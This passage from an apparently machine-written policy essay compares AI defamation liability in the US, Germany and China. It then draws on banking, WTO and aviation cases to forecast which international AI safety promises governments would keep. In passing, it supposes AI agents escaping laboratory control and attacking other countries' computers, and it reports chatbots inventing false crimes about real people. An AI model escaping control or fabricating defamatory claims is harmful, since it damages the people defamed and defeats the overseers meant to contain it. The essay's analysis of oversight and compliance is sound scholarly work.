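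The red flag rule could limit this leniency. The Opinion does not include it, but People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026) reports that the court's judicial committee does not rule out applying it to AI companies through article 1197 of the Civil Code. That article makes an online provider jointly liable if it did nothing when it knew, or should have known, that a user was violating someone's rights. American courts have read their version more narrowly, and usually require the provider to be aware of particular infringing items. A developer that receives fifty similar complaints could therefore face a greater risk of liability in Beijing than a website would under the original American rule.

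The United States never extended takedown duties to defamation in general. Section 230, a separate 1996 statute, protects websites from most claims over what their users post, and in 1997 a federal appeals court held that this protection continues even after a victim complains. China thus took a rule from American copyright law and applied it to defamation, where American law already had the opposite rule.

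### One false statement in three systems

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells anyone who asks about a small roofing company that its owner was convicted of fraud. Customers cancel their orders, and the owner learns why only after a month. She writes to the developer, which blocks the statement within two days, but the company still goes out of business.

| | United States | European Union (Germany) | China |
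|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Defamation under state law | False statements that endanger a business, or violation of personality rights | Violation of the right to reputation |
| What she must prove | A false statement of fact, carelessness and the loss | Falsity, for an order to stop; also fault and loss, for damages | Notice and failure to act, or some other fault |
| Likely defendant | Developer | Developer | Developer if it ignored a notice; a user who spread or induced the statement |
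| Main remedy | Money | A court order against repetition | An order to stop, an apology and compensation |

Strict liability would not help a person defamed by an AI model in the United States. Courts there rarely allow it for purely financial losses, and since 1974 the Supreme Court has required at least some fault before a person can win damages for defamation on a matter of public concern. But Section 230 would probably not protect the developer, because it covers information that someone else provided, and the developer's own model composed the statement.

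Proving carelessness would be the hard part. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon realised that the story was false, and because Walters had lost nothing. The court also refused to infer carelessness merely because the model makes mistakes, since that would amount to strict liability.

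The roofer's case is stronger because her customers believed the statement and acted on it. It resembles the lawsuit that Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, brought against Google in 2025. Google's AI summary had contained the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts, and it is seeking more than $100 million. Like Wolf River, the roofer could use discovery to find out how often the model had invented crimes in the developer's own tests. A jury could then compensate her for the whole month. It would be harder for her to get an order barring the chatbot from repeating the claim, because American judges are reluctant to restrain speech in advance.

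In Germany, the new Product Liability Directive would not cover the owner's losses, because they are financial. She would use older national law, which allows an order against false statements without proof of fault. In 2024 a court in Kiel issued such an order against a business information service whose software had wrongly announced that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The court held that automation did not excuse the service. In 2025 a Hamburg court issued a temporary order against Elon Musk's company xAI over a false statement by its chatbot Grok about a campaign group's funding. To get damages for the lost month, the owner would have to prove fault without anything like American discovery. She could also demand under the GDPR that the developer correct false data about her.

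In China, she would probably get no compensation from the developer under article 7, even for the month before the notice, because it acted within two days. She could still argue that the developer was at fault earlier under article 3, or that it had ignored a red flag. This argument has some chance, since People's Court Daily mentions a case in which a court held a provider liable after its AI invented a criminal charge. If the developer had done nothing, she could have asked for an urgent order to make it act. Article 8 of the Opinion allows such orders before a full trial, according to China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026).

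A person who spread the statement would be easier to hold liable. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports a Beijing judgment from March against a user who had used AI to make false videos about a dead livestreaming host. The host's agency sued over the damage to its own reputation. The judge said that users must check AI-generated material before they publish it, and ordered an apology and compensation. An American court would rarely order an apology, because the First Amendment protects against forced speech.

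The roofer would therefore have her best chance of winning large damages in the United States, getting a quick court order in Germany, and receiving an apology in China. All three systems require fault, or something close to it, before the developer has to pay for the lost month. The EU classifies software as a product and the Hangzhou court classified a chatbot as a service, but neither classification affects her claim, as it would if the chatbot had injured her.

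### How the four views did

Watson's view fits product liability best. Strict liability moved from American judges to a European directive and then to Japan and China, and the doctrinal tradition of the receiving country did little to slow it. His view fits AI less well. The Chinese drafters followed foreign AI law while they worked, according to People's Court Daily, and they could have copied the EU's new directive, but they chose fault-based liability for most claims because they were worried about the industry.

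Courts in all three systems hesitated to apply a rule for faulty goods to faulty information. American judges refused to treat a mushroom guide's contents as a product, European judges refused to treat a newspaper's health tip as one, and a Chinese court reached a similar result for a chatbot's answer. Their reasons differed, and the Chinese court relied partly on China's own AI rules, but the similar results count against Legrand's view, which would have expected lawyers in the three systems to think about chatbots in incompatible ways. Teubner's view fits better, because the safe harbour changed its function when Chinese legislators attached it to their own law of civil wrongs, and again when judges needed an answer for AI.

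Kahn-Freund's emphasis on institutions and organised groups explains the most. Nearly everything that kept product liability suits rare outside the United States was an institution, such as the way lawyers earn their fees, and industry opposition helps explain why California's liability provisions disappeared. The new European directive will be a better test than the old one, because the EU has now borrowed a little of the supporting procedure as well as the rule. If European claims over software increase sharply in the next few years, access to evidence was a large part of the problem; if not, fees and damages probably mattered more.

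Coordination has made the least progress. A 2010 American statute stops US courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as American law does, or the defendant would have lost in an American court too. The 2019 Hague convention on recognising foreign judgments excludes defamation. A roofer in Munich who won defamation damages from a Californian developer might therefore have trouble collecting them in California.

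The three systems increasingly require the same evidence. American claimants can obtain test records through discovery, and European courts will be able to order their disclosure. China Youth Daily reports that in Chinese copyright cases, a developer that denies infringement must produce evidence about its training data and how its model works. A developer could keep one set of records for all three systems, even though the courts in each would use them to answer a different legal question.

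## What past failures predict about international AI safety coordination

No foreign government forced Vietnam or South Korea to borrow AI rules. Under an international agreement on AI safety, however, each member would press the others to adopt the rules and would worry about whether they kept them. Governments have made such agreements on banking, intellectual property and aviation, and in all three fields they found it easier to pass the promised rules than to enforce them.

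### Banking standards in East Asia

In July 1997 Thailand let its currency fall, and a financial crisis spread across much of East Asia. Western officials mostly blamed weak bank supervision and cosy relations between banks, companies and governments. International bodies promoted twelve sets of standards, on subjects from bank supervision to accounting, and most governments in the region promised to adopt them. The standards were voluntary, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF) made adopting some of them a condition of its rescue loans.

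Walter (2004) argued in *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?* that whether a government keeps a promise to apply a voluntary standard depends on how much it costs banks and companies to change, and how much it costs outsiders, such as investors and the IMF, to check whether they have. If both costs are high, a government can adopt the standard to please foreigners but not apply it, which pleases its own banks. Walter's later book on Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand, *Governing Finance*, calls this "mock" compliance. A crisis makes it more likely, because foreign pressure rises when banks are least able to afford compliance.

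An international promise can fail at four points. The legislature may refuse to pass the law. The government may choose not to enforce it strictly, which bank regulators call forbearance. Officials may lack the skill to enforce it or may take bribes, and companies may disobey it. Only the first failure is easy to see from abroad. Foreigners often can't tell the other three apart, so a government can blame its officials for a failure it wanted.

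The clearest example is a rule from the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors. It requires a bank to have capital, roughly its owners' money, worth at least 8% of its loans and other assets, weighted by risk. In a World Bank survey, 90% of countries said they had adopted this minimum. But the reported ratio is accurate only if banks admit their losses. Suppose a bank has capital of 10 and loans of 100, and borrowers will never repay 5 of that 100. If the bank admits this, its capital falls to 5 and its ratio to about 5%, below the minimum. If the regulator lets it relabel the bad loans as "restructured" and healthy, it can keep reporting 10%.

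Thai regulators allowed something similar. The Singaporean bank DBS owned a Thai bank that was solvent under Thai accounting rules. Under Singapore's rules, its bad loans were about five times larger and it was technically insolvent. In Japan, more than half the core capital of the major banks consisted of expected tax savings, which had value only if the banks returned to profit.

Walter compared the official ratios with ratings of banks' financial strength from the credit agency Moody's, which run from A (strongest) to E (weakest).

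| | Average official capital ratio, early 2002 | Moody's rating, March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 27.4% | B |
| Indonesia | 19.3% | E |
| Hong Kong | 16.0% | C+ |
| Thailand | 13.1% | D− |
| Malaysia | 12.6% | D+ |
| United States | 12.4% | B |
| South Korea | 10.8% | D− |
| Japan | 10.5% | D− |

Indonesian banks reported more capital than American ones, yet they got the lowest possible rating. Singapore and Hong Kong applied the capital rule properly and set their own minimum at 12%. Walter's explanation was that the crisis had done less damage to their banks and companies, so they were able to comply. He did not attribute the difference to wealth, since Japan was also rich, or to independent regulators, since Singapore had none.

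The evidence has gaps. Moody's rated banks' strength, not their compliance with the Basel rule, which was loose enough that a bank could follow it and still be weak. Walter also compared two other standards. Eight of the ten major East Asian economies met an IMF standard for publishing economic data, while none had fully adopted international accounting standards. The data standard was cheap to meet and easy to check, and the accounting standards were neither, so the comparison can't show whether cost or ease of checking mattered more. The countries had also openly declined to adopt the accounting standards in full, so they weren't pretending to comply.

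Even a promise that a government keeps may not prevent an accident. Thailand began posting figures under the IMF's data standard in September 1996, and its currency collapsed less than ten months later.

Carney (2011), in *Financial Regulatory Harmonization in East Asia*, agreed that East Asian companies and governments generally pretended to comply with international corporate governance rules. He still thought the region could harmonise its rules, but not around the "best practices" that the IMF and similar bodies recommended.

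### Intellectual property in China

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has stronger tools than the Basel Committee. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property is binding, and one member can bring a complaint against another before a panel of trade experts. China rewrote its patent, copyright and trademark laws before it joined in December 2001. American companies soon complained that Chinese officials did not enforce the new laws.

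The United States brought a case in April 2007, and the panel reported in January 2009. The most important claim concerned criminal law. Chinese prosecutors could not charge people for copying DVDs unless they had at least 500 copies, while the WTO agreement requires criminal penalties for piracy "on a commercial scale". The panel took "commercial scale" to mean the usual size of a business selling that product in that market. The American lawyers had submitted press articles and figures from police raids, but no data on what was usual in China. ASIL's *WTO Panel Report on Consistency of Chinese Intellectual Property Standards* stresses that the panel held only that the United States had failed to prove its case, and did not approve the thresholds. USTR, the American trade office, called this part of the result disappointing.

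The United States won two smaller claims, and China quickly changed both laws. Yu (2023), in *Two Decades of TRIPS in China*, calls the result a "paper victory". China stopped denying copyright to works that its censors banned, so foreign publishers gained copyright in books they still could not sell there. China also copied a sentence from the WTO agreement into its customs regulations, to stop officials from auctioning counterfeit goods after merely removing the label. But imports made up only 0.15% by value of the fakes that customs disposed of between 2005 and 2007, and customs auctioned none of those imports.

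The WTO agreement says that officials "shall have the authority" to order the destruction of counterfeit goods. The panel read this as requiring governments to give officials that power, but not requiring officials to use it. If an AI treaty said that regulators must have the authority to stop the release of an unsafe model, a government could comply without ever stopping one.

Enforcement improved mainly after China's leaders decided that their own economy needed it. In 2006 the government set out to make China an innovative economy within 15 years, and in 2008 it adopted a national strategy for intellectual property. Yu quotes the Chinese patent scholar Guo He, who wrote that foreign pressure caused the patent reforms of 1992 and 2000 but domestic needs caused the one in 2008. Chinese applicants filed just over 1,600 international patent applications around the time China joined the WTO.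 By 2019 they were filing more than applicants from any other country.

Chinese courts have awarded punitive damages in 1,471 intellectual property cases since 2021, according to CMS's *China Released Interpretation on the Application of Punitive Damages*, a law firm's note on new court guidance that took effect in May 2026. In 2025 the Supreme People's Court's specialist division awarded them in 30 cases, for a total of 1.13 billion yuan (about $160 million), according to China IP Law Update's *Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Chinese companies are mostly using the system against each other, since only 16.9% of that division's new cases involved anyone from outside mainland China, according to Asia IP's *Foreign-related IP cases grow in China, 2025 report shows* (2026).

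Heavy foreign pressure can also change a law, even when the legal argument is weak. In 2018 the United States filed a second complaint, about rules that it said forced foreign companies to hand over technology. Yu doubted that it would have succeeded, but China changed the disputed rules in March 2019, during a trade war in which the United States had put tariffs on a large share of Chinese exports. American complaints about China's practices have continued since then. China has been on the US priority watch list every year since 2005, and China IP Law Update's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR’s 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026) reports that the complaints still include technology transfer, trade secrets and counterfeits.

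Yu also suggests that the early reforms may have helped make the later ones possible. A law that almost nobody uses at first, like Japan's duty of loyalty, can become useful once companies have something to protect.

### How the UN audits aviation regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards for air travel. It doesn't inspect airlines directly, but since 1999 it has audited the national authorities that are supposed to enforce its standards, reaching 187 of its 193 member countries. Its auditors work through a list of standard questions, 790 in the 2020 edition, such as whether a country has enough qualified inspectors. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions that the auditors judge it to have answered satisfactorily.

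ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives results for 159 countries. Their average result rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024, but progress was uneven.

| What ICAO assesses | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% |
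| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Countries did best at passing laws and worst at fixing known problems, and the gap between the two grew slightly over the decade. The gap was much wider in western and central Africa, with 82.6% for legislation and 35.7% for resolving problems. Some of this is due to poverty rather than insincerity, since passing a law costs far less than employing inspectors.

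The audits still seem to do some good. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* lets anyone compare countries' scores, so a bad score is embarrassing. It can also be expensive, because the United States and the EU restrict airlines from countries whose oversight they distrust. Nigeria scored 70% in 2023, corrected many of the faults identified and reached 91% in April 2026, according to LogistAfrica's *Nigeria*.

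Of 89 repeat audits over the decade, 50 produced a higher score and 39 a lower one. Because scores can fall, the audits are more believable than a survey in which nine out of ten countries say they follow the capital rule.

ICAO partly credits the audits for the long fall in fatal accidents, though it acknowledges that better technology also helped, and there is no good way to separate the two effects. Fatal accidents are also too rare for yearly counts to show whether a regulator is doing its job. ICAO reports that scheduled airlines had four fatal accidents on about 38 million flights in 2025, and that one of them caused 260 of the year's 387 deaths. Disasters would be an even less reliable measure of how well governments regulate frontier AI, because a negligent government could go years without one and a careful government could still be unlucky.

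ICAO's auditors know that a safety process can exist on paper without being used, and in 2026 ICAO trained more than 110 of them to tell the difference, according to its newsletter *USOAP Insight* (2026). The newsletter also reports 2,862 new deficiency findings in 2025 and only 985 closed ones.

### Which AI promises governments would keep

Walter's two costs and the Chinese experience suggest fairly clearly that governments will keep promises that are cheap, that foreigners can check, or that their own companies want. They will probably adopt the others only on paper, if at all.

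| Promise | Cost at home | Can foreigners check? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make developers publish safety frameworks and test summaries | Low | Yes | Kept |
| Use an agreed test on released models | Fairly low | Yes, by repeating it | Kept |
| Protect model weights from theft | Moderate, but many developers want it | Partly | Kept, mostly for domestic reasons |
| Block the release of a model that fails a test | High | Partly | Adopted, then weakened through easier tests and exceptions |
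| Tell other governments about accidents inside a laboratory | High | Rarely | On paper |
| Limit what developers do with unreleased models | High | Hardly at all | On paper |

Legal protection for model weights will probably develop as patent protection did in China. A company that has spent billions of dollars training a model wants the police and courts to act against thieves, regardless of any treaty. Developers that give their weights away have less to protect, so support for such protection should be weaker where they dominate.

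It is hardest to predict whether governments would keep a promise to block a model's release. Customers would notice a missing model, and a foreign laboratory could test any model that was released. But a government could technically keep the promise by choosing an easier test, much as Thai regulators kept the 8% capital rule by changing what counted as a bad loan.

If China or the United States promptly told the other about even one laboratory accident that the other could not have discovered, it would seriously weaken the forecast, and the last two rows would look too pessimistic.

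### Signs that a government is faking compliance

The three cases suggest what to look for.

- **Definitions change while the headline rule stays the same.** A regulator might start classifying escapes by AI agents as "test behaviour", which nobody has to report.
- **Official results are much better than outsiders' results.** If a country's models all pass its own tests and fail the same tests elsewhere, its regulator is in the position of Indonesia's.
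- **A regulator never uses its powers.** An office that has received no reports and ordered no changes after several years may be lucky, but it is more likely to be idle.
- **The law arrives without staff or money.** Walter notes that governments can deliberately underfund the agency that is supposed to enforce a standard.
- **The judge has a reason to keep quiet.** The IMF could not easily say that a country's banks were short of capital, because this might start a run on them. An AI body that depends on developers for access to their models would face a similar temptation.

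Refusing inspection is a less reliable sign of noncompliance than it seems. By February 2004 the IMF had published no assessment of Singapore's, Indonesia's or Thailand's compliance with any of the twelve standards, yet Singapore was applying the capital rule strictly. Countries also postponed seven ICAO audit activities in 2025, and some of them may have had good reasons.

### Coordination in late 2026

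Most international work on AI safety so far belongs in the top two rows of the forecast. The network of government AI institutes, which China has not joined, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have compared methods for testing models in several languages and, in 2025, for testing agents. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science. Members probably cooperate so readily partly because they don't have to act on a bad result.

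The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States and the EU both signed on the first day, though a signature alone doesn't bind a country to carry out a treaty. China did not take part in the negotiations. The treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law against harmful uses of AI. It covers public authorities, but each country decides whether to apply the treaty's duties to private companies or deal with them by "other appropriate measures". It leaves out national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each member reports its own progress to a conference of the others. A country could therefore ratify the treaty, change very little for its frontier developers and still comply fully.

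In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists who summarise the evidence on AI every year, and a dialogue among governments, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with civilian AI, and neither can tell a government what to do. The United States still voted against the list of panel members in February 2026. The vote was odd by Walter's reasoning, because the panel requires almost nothing of its critics. The United States objected to the UN having any role in governing AI, which a theory about the burden of compliance does not explain.

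In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials have presented it largely as a way to share AI with developing countries. Governments that want models, chips or training have a reason to join whatever they think about safety, so a long membership list would be weak evidence that any member enforces a safety rule.

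The United States and China have also begun to deal with each other directly, agreeing in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and that the two presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The promise to use the new name takes little effort to keep and is easy to check, but it could cause trouble later if one side argues that an accident with an ordinary model is outside the agreement.

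Progress since then is hard to judge. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had launched the dialogue. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due that month. Bessent wanted a channel for each side to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its models. Neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after a warning. That week, President Trump rejected global AI regulation while President Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

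The forecast implies that the channel will exist but that the two governments will seldom use it to report their own failures, because a warning would reveal to a rival what a laboratory was working on and how it had lost control. Governments have more reason to call when the other side is about to notice anyway, for example because escaped agents are already attacking the other side's computers. Even then, the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

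### Reasons to doubt the forecast

Scholars tend to study dramatic failures more than quiet successes. Walter chose East Asia after a crisis, when compliance was unusually burdensome, and the WTO case exists only because the United States was angry enough to bring it. One quieter success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries gave up nearly all production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising again, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. This success makes the forecast more hopeful for moderately burdensome promises, such as blocking the release of a model that fails a clear test. It does little for promises about what happens inside a laboratory, because those can't be checked from another country the way the gas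 emissions were.

This criticism applies less to the aviation figures because ICAO audits almost every country, not just the notorious ones. In its audits, partial compliance is normal and enforcement is the weakest part.

There are also few frontier AI developers, so a small group of officials could get to know every frontier laboratory in their country, whereas a bank supervisor may have hundreds of banks to watch and counterfeiters are countless. Disobedience and incompetence should therefore cause less trouble than they did in banking, but forbearance, when regulators choose not to enforce a rule, could cause more. Fitch, a rating agency, thought that the American rule on tax savings would by itself have forced Japan to rescue, nationalise or close most of its important banks, so Japanese regulators had a strong reason not to apply it. A government with two or three leading AI developers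 would be similarly reluctant to stop one of them. Having few developers to supervise also helps less when one of them publishes its model's weights, because anyone with enough computers can then modify the model.

Fear might create demand for AI safety rules, as Chinese companies eventually did for patents. Banking rules imposed immediate costs on a few banks, while the benefits came later and were shared by everybody. But a leader who expects to suffer from an AI disaster within a few years would see safety rules as bringing a personal benefit soon. The American order against Anthropic in June shows that a worried government will act against a leading company, at least for a few weeks. Promises about biological weapons and runaway agents therefore have a better chance than the table suggests.

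Fear of a shared danger has failed to restrain governments when nobody could check whether they were complying. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The treaty provided for no inspections, and Moscow did not admit the violation until 1992. Each side may have feared the other's weapons more than the risk of disease. Governments that fear AI could likewise conclude that the safest course is to stay ahead.

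Rivalry between the United States and China may be the most serious problem for a forecast built on these cases. The IMF could withhold loans from Indonesia, and the WTO could offer China access to foreign markets. No organisation has that kind of power over the United States or today's China. If each country thinks a delay would put the other ahead, both will break promises that slow them down, and the differences between their courts and regulators will hardly matter.

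Rivals can still keep an agreement they can check. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles let each side inspect the other's bases, and by 1991 the two had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty, and in 2019 it withdrew. So between the United States and China, the ability to check compliance should matter more than the forecast allows, and domestic law should matter less. The EU is not racing either of them in the same way, so whether it keeps its promises should depend more on whether its AI Office has the staff and the will to use its powers.
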